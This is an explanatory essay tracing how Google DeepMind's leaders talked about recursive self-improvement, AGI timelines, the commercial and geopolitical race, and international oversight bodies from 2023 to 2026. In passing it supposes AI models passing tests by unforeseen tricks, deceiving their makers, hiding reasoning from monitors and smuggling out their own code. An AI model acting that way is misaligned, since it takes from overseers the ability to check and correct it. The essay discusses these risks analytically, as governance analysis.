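# Google DeepMind's leaders on self-improving AI and the race to build it, 2023 to 2026

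## Who is speaking and what they are warning about

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. It began in London as a start-up called DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 and merged in 2023 with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. The laboratory builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and a growing share of its other products. Since 2023 its leaders have warned in public that the final stage of developing very capable AI is dangerous, partly because AI systems will by then be helping to build their successors, and partly because rival companies and countries are racing to build it. Over the same period, Google has released its models faster and faster.

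Two statements from 2026 show the difficulty. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that people could deal with the technical risks of AI, but only if they gave themselves "the time and space to get this next crucial step right", and that they were not doing so. The essay proposed a US-led body to test the most advanced models. By the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu was chief executive, and in an interview with the Financial Times he credited self-improvement, meaning AI that develops AI, for how much the laboratory's models had improved and how quickly they had come out, according to Stephen Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the Arabic version of the interview. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

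The statements do not flatly contradict each other. Hassabis was writing about the whole field, and he mentions self-improving systems only once, to say that they will need robust safeguards. Kavukcuoglu said that Google would not give up human oversight entirely, for fear of losing control of a superintelligence. Still, it is odd for a laboratory to warn that the field is moving faster than its understanding and then, a few months later, to name something it had warned about as a source of its own speed.

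### The speakers

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. He ran DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He made his earlier statements as the person in charge of Gemini and has spoken since then as an adviser.

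The change was less abrupt than the job titles suggest. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the notes that Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff. In his, Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu and the other leads had been in charge of the Gemini models "for a while". He said he was giving up daily management to have "the time and space to focus on the big picture", three weeks after he had asked for time and space for the whole field.

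Kavukcuoglu, a Turkish computer scientist, had by then spent 13 years at DeepMind. He started its deep learning team and led work on WaveNet, which generates speech, and DQN, which learned to play video games. He had been the laboratory's chief technology officer. His new title is senior vice president of Google DeepMind. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind* lists his responsibilities as Gemini development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that work with outside developers. He remains Google's chief AI architect.

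He reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Pichai is the only speaker here who is responsible for the whole company, including its advertising business, and accountable to its shareholders. In his August note, he told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work".

Shane Legg, another co-founder, does not have a comparable role in running the business. Since September 2026 he has been editor-in-chief of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on advanced AI. Its other directors are Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. In its launch announcement, the Institute warned that its contributors would not always agree and would probably change their minds, according to Dmytro Sizov's *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* (2026). Its essays are therefore poor evidence of company policy.

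### General intelligence and self-improvement

Nearly all of these people say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Hassabis sets a high bar. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation from early 2026, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He reasoned that the brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so nobody can be sure of having built it until a machine can do everything a brain can. He suggested testing a system by giving it only what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said current systems would clearly fail. By July 2026 he thought AGI was "probably only a few short years away". Other speakers set a lower bar, which explains some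 of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

Self-improvement could come before AGI in this sense, because a system might be very good at the work of building AI even if it were hopeless at inventing new physics.

That work involves many jobs. Engineers write the software that trains a model and keeps thousands of chips working together. Researchers think up changes to the design or the training data, test them on small models, and keep whatever helps. The main training run comes next, and further training then turns the raw model into something people can use. Testing and debugging go on throughout. An AI system that writes good code can take over some of these jobs, and one that can also plan an experiment, run it and interpret the results can take over more. If the new model is better at these jobs than the model that helped make it, the next round goes faster. This process,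 in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one and speeds up the next round, is called recursive self-improvement. The improvement happens from one model to the next, so no program has to rewrite itself while it runs.

Some people use the phrase for models that keep learning after their makers have finished training them. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) uses it this way, and reports Hassabis saying that Google was exploring such models. They would raise problems of their own, since the model in use would no longer be quite the one that was tested. But the warnings about a runaway loop mostly concern a different process, in which AI builds AI.

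An invented example shows how fast a self-improvement loop could go. If the first generation takes twelve months of work, and each new model makes the work go one and a half times as fast as before, the generations take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, and the total never passes 36 months however many follow. But if four of the original twelve months are spent waiting for training runs to finish, and better models can't shorten that wait, the generations take 12, 9.3, 7.6 and 6.4 months, and none ever takes less than four. Progress is then still fast, but not explosive. Much of the argument about self-improvement is over how large that fixed part is, and whether better AI would find ways to shrink it.

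Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects something close to the runaway case. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, Patel (2026) argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that automated AI research would compress enormous progress into one year, and that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027. Google DeepMind's own researchers treat self-improvement as one of several routes from AGI to superintelligence. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, also lists larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, and better coordination among AI agents.

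### From tools to a closed loop

The phrase "self-improvement" covers situations that differ a great deal in how much people still do.

- **Tools.** An engineer decides what to build and uses AI to build it faster. Hassabis in May 2026 called this "soft self-improvement".
- **Directed agents.** AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, do most of the work. People set the goals, step in when something goes wrong, and accept or reject the results.
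- **A closed loop.** AI chooses the research questions, runs the experiments and trains its successor, which then takes over the job. No human is in the loop, and "closing the loop" means getting to this point.

Google's published figures give a rough idea of where it stood in autumn 2026. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) took them from the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, one of the four new models. AI was writing more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement had risen from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September, yet around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. In writing code, then, Google had moved well beyond tools to directed agents, but it had not closed the loop. The figures also don't cover who decides which experiments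 are worth running, which may be harder to hand over.

People outside Google had also begun to talk as if the last stage were near. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that the self-improvement loop might be beginning to close, and listed some of the money and people involved. Lilian Weng had left a start-up she co-founded to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. A new company, Discovery Loop, planned to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first, with backing and computing power from Google. Axios added that an intelligence explosion inside the labs might still take far longer to change daily life.

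### Why the last stage worries them

Part of the worry is about time. Hassabis complained in July that "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology", and a closed loop would widen that gap. Suppose a model has a subtle fault, such as passing tests by a trick its testers did not foresee. While people do most of the building, months go by before the next model appears, and somebody may notice the trick. If the faulty model writes the training code and grades the training data for its successor, the successor can inherit the fault. With only weeks or days between generations, fewer people get a chance to catch it.

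Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu both say outright that they worry about control. An engineer can read ten changes a day before approving them, but not a thousand. Reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer is one of the better remaining checks. In the Institute's essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, argue that developers should fight to keep that reasoning readable, because newer designs let a model do more of its thinking out of sight. They suggest capping the amount of hidden computation, or requiring developers to show that a less transparent system is just as easy to monitor. Both remedies need a person who will turn down a better-performing design because nobody can see how it reasons, and a closed loop that selects for performance has no such person.

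Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has described the industry's trillion-dollar spending on chips and data centres as a bet on recursive self-improvement, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. He conceded that present revenue could not justify the outlay. If he is right about the bet, the spending makes sense only if recursive self-improvement, or something like it, works. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that being first to AGI was the company's constant guiding goal. In a closed loop, each step makes the next one faster. This makes the loop frightening, but it also makes it the thing most worth reaching first, because a firm that got there a little ahead might pull further ahead with every round.

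By a race, the leaders mean competition among companies and states in which each fears that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to another. Hassabis called it an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic competing for customers while the United States and China compete for power. All of them might prefer that everyone slow down. But if the others keep going, a company that stops loses its place without making anybody safer, and if the others slow down, a company that keeps going may win everything. Continuing therefore seems the better choice either way. This reasoning depends on believing that the others will not stop and that nobody could tell if they cheated, so an outside body that could change either belief would weaken it.

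The proposals from Google DeepMind's leaders repeatedly borrow from existing institutions. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its member states jointly fund accelerators that few of them could afford alone, and it publishes its findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is an American non-profit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street firms, licenses the people who sell securities and watches the markets for manipulation. Its members' fees fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

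## 2022 and 2023: calls for caution as Google speeds up

In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis urged caution about AI in an interview with Billy Perrigo of Time magazine. Perrigo gave the date of the interview in a later article, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025). Time published the first article, *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, on 12 January 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. Hassabis had given his warning before anyone knew how popular a chatbot could be, though a reader in January could easily have taken it for the complaint of a company that a rival had just overtaken.

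"I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," Hassabis told Perrigo. The phrase was once a Facebook motto that encouraged engineers to release products first and fix them later. Hassabis thought AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and he compared some of the people building it to experimentalists, many of whom "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". He asked his competitors to take more care, but did not ask for a law or a halt.

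Early in 2022 DeepMind published Chinchilla, research showing that much of the industry was training its most advanced models inefficiently and explaining how to get more capability out of the same computing power. Hassabis told Time that the company's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing was wrong, since less scrupulous firms could use the method to build stronger systems without proper safeguards. He said DeepMind published anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". That may well have been true, but a laboratory can make the same argument nearly every time, because in a crowded field somebody else usually knows or soon will.

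He also suggested that the industry might have to publish its findings less openly, because some readers, including nation states, used the research without contributing any. Publishing less openly would be a form of caution that slowed everyone except DeepMind.

It is unclear whether DeepMind could have slowed down if its leaders had wanted to. When they sold the company to Google in 2014 for about $500 million, they turned down a bigger offer from Facebook, partly because Google accepted their ethical red lines. They later spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure that would have kept any single corporation from controlling their AI, but Alphabet ended the talks in 2021. Hassabis would not tell Time whether the independent ethics board rumoured at the time of the sale existed, saying it was "all confidential". Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, chaired an internal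 review committee, which referred its disagreements to DeepMind's own executives. When asked what would happen if those executives disagreed with Alphabet, she said, "We haven't had that issue yet."

### ChatGPT, Bard and the merger

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Google had been demonstrating language models for years but had no public chatbot, and its managers declared a "code red" that December. On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT. In *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, an interview published the same day in the Swiss newspaper NZZ, Fulterer (2023) wrote that DeepMind was now working on competing with ChatGPT too. Bard's launch was hurried. In Google's first advertisement the chatbot got a fact wrong about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Google opened Bard to users in the United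 States and Britain on 21 March.

In an interview for Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023), published on 2 March, Hassabis called the AI of the time "pretty interesting and very useful" but still "somewhat toy demonstrations" and "far from perfect". He was speaking of the whole field, which included Bard.

On 20 April 2023 Pichai announced the merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, under Hassabis. Until then DeepMind had been a company within Alphabet but outside Google, which Hassabis said was part of the terms of its sale. He said DeepMind was to pursue general AI and use AI to speed up science, while Google Brain worked closer to the products. According to The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (2023), an interview with him released on 10 July, Google wanted the combined group to be more competitive and to get AI products to market faster.

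Asked whether Google had panicked, Hassabis accepted the sequence of events but called the connection between ChatGPT and the merger "more indirect". He said the leading laboratories all had language models of roughly the same ability, so they were surprised by the public's demand for ChatGPT rather than by its technology. Google concluded from that demand that AI was ready to leave the laboratory. At that stage, he said, a company needs to choose fewer projects, stop duplicating work and pool its computing power. This is a reasonable case for a merger, but it doesn't do much to separate the decision from ChatGPT, since by his own account Google judged that AI was ready from the public's response to a rival's product.

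He also welcomed the change because he thought product work and AGI research would help each other, in what he called "a really neat feedback loop". A universal assistant that could plan a trip or help with a day's work would need better planning, memory and reasoning, and he believed AGI needed the same things. If he was right, Google could no longer speed up its products without also speeding up AGI research, because much of the work was the same. He hoped the new organisation would bring "even more and faster paced breakthroughs".

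Google DeepMind's first large result was Gemini, a family of models built to handle images, sound and video as well as text. Google released it on 6 December 2023, less than eight months after announcing the merger. It put the middle-sized of the three models into Bard that day but held back the largest, Ultra, until February 2024 for further safety testing, a delay of about two months.

### The extinction statement

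Between the merger and Gemini, Hassabis signed a stark public warning about AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, announced a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed with the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* include five people from Google DeepMind: Hassabis, Legg, Ibrahim, and the researchers David Silver and Ian Goodfellow. James Manyika, who worked elsewhere in Google, and Anca Dragan, then still a professor at Berkeley, also signed. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which means the heads of three closely competing laboratories all endorsed the view that AI poses a risk of extinction.

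The signatories had agreed on very little else. The sentence doesn't cover how extinction might happen, how likely it is, or what anybody should do differently. Its sponsors kept it short so that people who disagreed about such things could all sign, and they wanted to show how many experts took the danger seriously. It made the subject respectable, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular model should be released.

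The Verge's interviewer asked Hassabis how he could sign this and also set out to win. "It is a tension, it's a creative tension," he answered, and he explained it with a Google slogan, "bold and responsible". He said boldness meant pursuing benefits such as AlphaFold, and responsibility meant trying to foresee problems instead of discovering them fifteen years later, as had happened with social media. This explanation does not settle what to do when the two conflict, for instance when another month of testing would let a competitor launch first.

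Hassabis could leave that open because he thought there was time. He said of the extinction risk that "we're nowhere near that now", and that it was not a question for the next few years either. He wanted researchers, governments and others to use "the next five, 10, whatever it is years" to prepare, above all by developing better tests of what advanced systems can do. He said existing ideas for such tests were still mostly theoretical and philosophical. He would not be surprised to see something like AGI within a decade. But two months earlier, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) had reported him saying that human-level AI could be just a few years away. If the shorter estimate was right, there was much less time to prepare than he was counting on.

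### A panel like the one on climate

Hassabis gave several interviews in the weeks before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, on 1 and 2 November 2023. One of them, Evan Davis's 29-minute *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis* (2023), ranged from Google's answer to ChatGPT to possible human extinction.

Hassabis made his most concrete proposal in an interview with the Guardian. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he wanted the world to treat the risk from AI as seriously as climate change. He said governments had taken too long to coordinate on climate change, people were now living with the consequences, and the world could not afford the same delay with AI. He proposed starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations panel that assesses the published science and reports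 on it to governments. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, had recently suggested the same thing. Hassabis also hoped for equivalents of CERN and the IAEA, an idea he developed later.

The comparison with the IPCC has two problems. The IPCC has existed since 1988, which covers most of the delay Hassabis was complaining about. It gave governments a shared account of the science, but they still disagreed about who should cut emissions and by how much. It is also slow, taking roughly five to seven years over each full assessment, which suits a problem that builds up over decades. Hassabis expected AGI perhaps within ten years, and that same month Legg gave a 50% chance of it within five. A panel working at the IPCC's pace might have managed one report. Still, a shared account of the risks would have been useful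 in 2023, when governments were only starting to talk to one another about them, as the summit showed.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the whole campaign was harmful. On the weekend before the summit, he accused Hassabis, Altman and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying". He argued that frightening people about AI leads governments to regulate it heavily, and that heavy regulation would kill open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. A few companies on the American West Coast and in China would then control the technology, which LeCun regarded as the real catastrophe. He also believed engineers could build AI systems that were safe and stayed under human control.

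Hassabis answered on the Tuesday in a CNBC interview, which NBC Chicago reproduced in *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He denied seeking "regulatory capture", where an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. He was worried about immediate harms such as deepfakes and bias, about criminals or hostile states misusing general-purpose systems, and, in the longer term, about whether people could control AGI and give it goals it would stick to. He said it was better to start work on all this early than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

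LeCun was right that big companies can often live with rules that would put a small one out of business, and he had an interest of his own, since Meta was giving its models away. But his charge doesn't fit what Hassabis said publicly in 2023. When The Verge asked him in July about restricting open models, he said open access was fine for now because the systems weren't powerful enough to be very risky, and that society as a whole would have to decide what to do when they were. A scientific panel and more research on testing would not have shut anyone out of the market either. It seems to me that the better criticism of the 2023 proposals is that they would not have cost Google much.

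### Legg on timelines and safety

The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023) came out on 26 October, a few days before the summit. Legg, then Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, a lower bar than Hassabis's. To check whether a system qualified, he would run a very wide set of tests and then invite people to look for ordinary mental tasks that it still failed. If they could find none with some effort, he would accept it as AGI.

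He gave a 50% chance of this by 2028. He had held much the same view since about 2001. In a 2011 blog post, he had put the most likely year at 2025 and the average of his estimates at 2028. He told Patel that he saw no big obstacles left, only problems that a few more years of research would probably solve.

He thought that trying to contain a very capable AI was "probably not a winning strategy", so developers had to make it ethical from the start. He pointed out that a language model gives its first response, whereas a person with a hard moral decision stops, lists the options, works out what each would lead to and judges them against their values. He wanted AI systems to do the same, with people checking the reasoning as well as the result.

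Patel objected that a system could understand ethics perfectly and still not care about it. He asked what would make a system that had read both Mao and the moral philosophers follow one and not the other. Legg proposed specifying the principles, questioning the system hard about them and monitoring its decisions once it was in use. When Patel asked how a system would come to hold the right values, Legg said, "Yeah, that's the challenge." His proposal therefore depends heavily on people being able to read and judge the system's reasoning, which gets harder as systems get faster and make more decisions.

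Patel also asked whether a laboratory should decide in advance which capabilities would require it to have certain protections in place or else pause. Legg thought this sensible but "actually quite hard to do". Anthropic had already published rules of this kind, and Google DeepMind, which was considering doing so, issued its own the following May.

Legg was franker than Hassabis about DeepMind's effect on the pace of the field. He had worried about AGI safety since before DeepMind existed, yet its first safety hire, in about 2013, would take the job only part-time because he feared it would damage his career. Asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities, Legg said it was hard to judge, but "I think we have accelerated capabilities". He added that other people would have made most of the same advances before long. Hassabis had given a similar reason for publishing Chinchilla.

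### How little anyone said about self-improvement

Hassabis and Legg spent much of 2023 warning about AI, but they hardly ever mentioned AI that builds better AI. The dangers in the Time article are toxic chemicals, hacking, disinformation and carelessness. The extinction statement gives no mechanism. Hassabis came closest to the subject in the CNBC interview, when he raised the question of controlling AGI, but he was talking about the goals of a finished system and did not mention the process that might produce its successor.

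Hassabis did describe something like self-improvement to The Verge, presenting it as a convenience. Asked about the low-paid workers around the world who label data and rate chatbots' answers, he replied that AI systems might in time "bootstrap themselves", with different versions of a model rating one another's answers and people checking only a sample at the end. He cited AlphaZero as a precedent. This DeepMind program began by playing chess and Go at random, then played itself tens of millions of times and trained better and better versions of itself. Even then, he said, its makers had to test it against a human champion or an independent program to be sure that their own measurements were right.

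That last check is easy in chess, where anybody can see who won, but much harder for a system that writes essays or does research. Hassabis had said in the same interview that good tests for such systems did not yet exist. His two remarks together come close to the later worry about a closed loop, though he did not connect them.

Legg talked about "positive feedback loops" in which human researchers and investors carry out every step. Better algorithms make data and computing power more valuable, so people invest more in both, which in turn rewards anyone who finds an even better algorithm. The loop becomes recursive self-improvement only when AI takes over the search for algorithms.

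In 2023 that probably seemed a long way off. Hassabis told The Verge that year that language models were expert at language and perhaps at a few other things, "like math and possibly coding". When Perrigo interviewed him again in April 2025, he thought coding assistants were getting "pretty good" and that an automated researcher able to contribute to AI research was a few years away. One of the hardest problems, he now said, was how to build guardrails that "self improving" systems could not move.

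## 2024 to spring 2025: a CERN for the last steps to AGI

In *Demis Hassabis*, a podcast interview from February 2024, Patel asked whether an AGI, once built, would speed up further AI research, perhaps over months and years rather than overnight. The question had barely come up in 2023. Hassabis thought such a speedup was "potentially possible". He said that language models could already write decent code and that other DeepMind systems could prove theorems, and he could imagine better versions of both "designing and helping us build future versions of themselves". He added that developers would have to think about the safety implications.

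He also said that it depended partly on what society decided to use the first such systems for. On this view self-improvement is a choice, because people could set an early AGI to work on medicine instead of AI research. But society had no means of making that choice in 2024. The companies would make it, and each had a strong commercial reason to pick AI research.

Patel then asked what Hassabis would need to know before continuing to develop a model that might set off an intelligence explosion, meaning self-improvement too fast for its makers to control. Hassabis said that nobody yet understood the systems well enough to list the requirements, and that researchers had a few years to devise the right tests. Formal proofs would be ideal, but he expected to settle for measured limits on what a system could do. Above all he wanted to rule out deception, because people can use an honest system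 to help them examine it. He compared this to playing chess against Garry Kasparov, whose moves he could never find himself but could follow once Kasparov explained them. The comparison fairly illustrates how a weaker mind can check a stronger one, but it assumes that Kasparov is telling the truth and that his explanation can be checked against the board. Someone reading an AI system's reasons for changing its successor's training code may have neither an honest explanation nor an independent way to check it.

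Hassabis could imagine stopping the training of Gemini 2 if the model showed a capability that nobody expected, or did something its makers had told it not to do and then lied about it. "Ideally", he said, the laboratory would pause and "really get to the bottom of why it was doing those things". He didn't say who would make the decision, or what Google would do if a competitor used the time to overtake it. This pause depended only on how Google's own model behaved, whereas the one he supported at Davos in January 2026 depended on everybody else joining in.

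In the same hour, he said that Google DeepMind had to "push scaling as hard as we can". Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. Nobody knew whether the gains would run out, and he thought the way to find out was to try. About half the lab's effort went into scaling and the other half into new designs and algorithms. He expected Google to have more computing power that year than any other research lab, "by far".

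He said each generation of models should use at most about ten times the computing power of the one before, and he gave engineering reasons for this limit. A single data centre holds only so many chips, and engineers have to readjust a model's settings at each new size because predictions made several steps ahead often fail. He also mentioned that new capabilities can arrive suddenly as models grow, and he had said that an unexpected capability might make him pause. Google was still scaling its models in the largest steps it could manage, which could lead to such a capability.

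### How the proposal changed

Hassabis had brought up CERN a few months earlier in a Guardian interview, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023). According to OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis*, the stage after the scientific panel would be "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", and one day there might be an equivalent of the IAEA "which actually audits these things".

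By the middle of 2024, Hassabis had extended the CERN comparison to building AGI itself. According to a listener's notes on Google DeepMind's own podcast, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum as *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, he said a "CERN for AI" was still the best path for the final few years of the AGI project. In this plan, countries would cooperate to build AGI on designs they knew to be safe, and afterwards everyone could have their own AGI.

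A CERN for AI safety would study models that companies continued to build and sell, and Google would have to give it some access to its systems and perhaps some staff. A CERN for the final years of the AGI project would build AGI. For that to work, Google and its rivals would have to hand over their most advanced work, or at least stop competing with the joint effort, and so give up the chance to build AGI first.

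For the years before that, he wanted much less. In the same notes, he recommended that governments update existing rules in fields such as health and transport, learn to test the most advanced models, and perhaps regulate further in a couple of years. He reasoned that any law written five years earlier would have covered a quite different technology. In a Fortune essay that November, *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) asked industry, government, academia and civil society to work together on rules that encourage innovation, but did not mention a joint project.

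In February 2025 governments met in Paris for the third AI summit. Hassabis told Axios (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*) that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe. He said rules had to be international, or "you'll get nations competing". But the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, which critics had already faulted for containing no enforceable commitments, according to AFP's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025). 58 countries, including China, supported it. At the summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative sector". Axios noted that Hassabis had no specific plan for bringing countries together.

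In 2023 he had held up the climate panel as a model. In Paris he used climate as an example of failure: "There seems to be less cooperation. That doesn't bode well." He was even more pessimistic when he spoke to Perrigo for Time that April. He did not believe countries would act together on climate quickly enough to matter, and he expected technology, including AI, to solve the problem instead. This is awkward for his argument that countries should act together on AI, because they could not count on a later invention to help if they failed. The best answer is probably that AI needs far fewer people to agree. Cutting emissions requires nearly every country to act, whereas a handful of companies in two countries do most of the work at the frontier of AI.

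Asked in the Time interview what kept him up at night, Hassabis said he worried about standards and cooperation among countries, companies and researchers "as we get towards the final steps of AGI", which he put perhaps five to ten years away. He wanted the standards to cover how developers build the systems, what goals they give them, and how people use them. In the accompanying profile, Perrigo (2025), *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*, Hassabis argued that cooperation on safety was "in everyone's self-interest". Nobody gains from a disaster, but it is less obvious that waiting is in each developer's interest, because the first to wait still falls behind in the race.

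### Three bodies

Together, these remarks describe three institutions. One is a joint research project in which countries, companies and researchers would carry out the last steps to AGI. Hassabis did not say who would pay for it, who would own the result, or whether the companies would have to close their own programmes. He also did not say when it would begin, which may be the hardest question. Until AGI arrives, people will argue about whether it is five or ten years away. If AI systems take over much of AI research before then, a project that waits for agreement that the final steps have been reached could start after the most dangerous part has begun.

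DailyAI's *AGI by 2035* (2025) reported in April 2025 that Hassabis was calling for a CERN-style research hub and an oversight body like the IAEA. The oversight body would monitor everyone outside the hub. IAEA inspectors can weigh, sample and seal uranium, but AI inspectors could not do the same with a trained model, which is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who obtains it can copy. The closest equivalent to uranium is advanced chips, which are expensive, hard to make and easier to count. Counting them would show who could train a very large model, but not whether the model was safe. Hassabis had told Patel that there were no good enough tests for whether a system could deceive people or smuggle out its own code. He also left open whether inspectors could enter a company's data centre without permission and what would happen to a country that refused them.

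A wider political body would settle what AGI is for. Hassabis told Patel that the technology was "much bigger than any one company or even industry in general", and he wanted the whole of society to decide how to use it and how not to, ideally through a discussion "at sort of the UN level". Governments, universities and civil society would all belong to the body. It could decide whether early AGI systems should work on AI research at all, a choice he had said was society's to make. He did not say whether it could give orders to the research project or only advise it. Requiring consensus would let any one country block a decision, but countries that lost a vote might leave and build AGI themselves.

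China's place in a joint AGI project is unclear. Hassabis told Perrigo that American controls on selling chips to China were "fine", though he wanted to avoid choices that lead to an "antagonistic" situation. In the same conversation he defended Google's decision to work with armed forces, arguing that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win out. That belief is a reason to keep China out of the project, but without China the project would not stop the most important race.

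### How far the comparison with CERN goes

CERN began in 1954, as European science recovered from the war. Israel and 22 European member states funded the laboratory when Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, examined the idea of a CERN for AI. Each state sends two delegates to the council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has only one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, which makes it hard for one rich member to take over. This shared control is the most useful part of the comparison, because it shows that states can run a very expensive scientific machine together for decades.

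But no European country could have built CERN's accelerators alone, so they had a reason to share them that Google lacks. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers contributed to the largest accelerator over a decade. The leading AI companies can each afford their own programme, and the company with the most computing power gains the least from pooling it.

CERN also has no commercial rival and has never needed to stop anyone else from doing physics. Its physicists publish what they find, and a discovery like the Higgs boson can't be sold or used to win a war. A company or government that read a published method for building AGI could build its own, so the joint project would have to keep at least some of its work secret. It would also need control of enough of the world's computing power to stay ahead and a way to deal with outsiders who raced on.

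A laboratory devoted only to safety research would avoid some of these difficulties, but Chatham House saw other problems with it. It would probably lack the most capable models, so it would depend on what the companies chose to share and would often learn of dangers late. It might struggle to recruit researchers who wanted to work on the newest systems. It could even make things worse by drawing safety specialists out of the companies, where they could see problems as they arose. These are good reasons to prefer a project that builds the models itself, but such a project would again raise the problems of secrecy and rivals.

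### Brundage's design

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, took the idea much further than Hassabis. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley* set out a plan in which a small but growing group of companies and countries would first build highly secure chips and data centres together. They would then pool their safety research, agree on how to take AI beyond human ability, and do so. Finally, they would spread the benefits, mostly through weaker versions of the resulting models. Security comes first because thieves could take any capability the group developed before securing its machines. Brundage wanted a single project partly because the best safety and security engineers are scattered among competing firms, and partly because a project far ahead of everyone else can take its time.

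His plan still includes self-improvement. In the second stage, AI systems would do safety research under human supervision. In the third, the group would begin to move computing power from automated safety research to automated research on making AI more capable. Self-improvement would therefore begin inside the joint project, with agreed tests along the way and no competitor a month behind. This seems to be the best argument for the plan, because a company that finds something worrying in its model today has to weigh a delay against its market position, while a project with a long lead would not.

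Security on this scale does not exist yet. Brundage wrote that the only secure AI data centres were small. Chips had protected areas that were harder to steal from, but these could not hold a full-sized model. He suggested that governments push chipmakers to improve these areas, and that an agency such as America's National Security Agency regularly attack the project's defences to test them. He also proposed trying out a system in which no single researcher knows all the methods, to limit the damage from one leak or defection.

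One objection is that all this sounds more like the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, and that a secret project would frighten outsiders into racing harder. Brundage replied that the weights must stay secret but the organisation need not. The project could publish who is allowed to see a model and who can change its goals, protect staff who report wrongdoing, and let outside scientists study the models on site or through controlled connections. He admitted that dividing up knowledge of the methods might make it impossible to earn outsiders' trust, and that the project might then have to rely on its lead in computing power. Hassabis had described a similar conflict to Patel. He expected that within three to five years laboratories would want systems cut off from outside networks, but he also wanted academics and government institutes to be able to test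 the models.

Countries that stay out are a harder problem, because one of them might catch up, and China was building its own chip industry. Brundage answered that the project would draw on talent from all its members and use whatever outsiders published while releasing only some of its own methods, so even an outsider with as many chips would get less out of them. One could object that an outsider need not catch up to be dangerous, since its model might still be good enough to help design a biological weapon. Brundage conceded this for some capabilities, but answered that the project's stronger AI could help with defence, alongside physical protections against disease.

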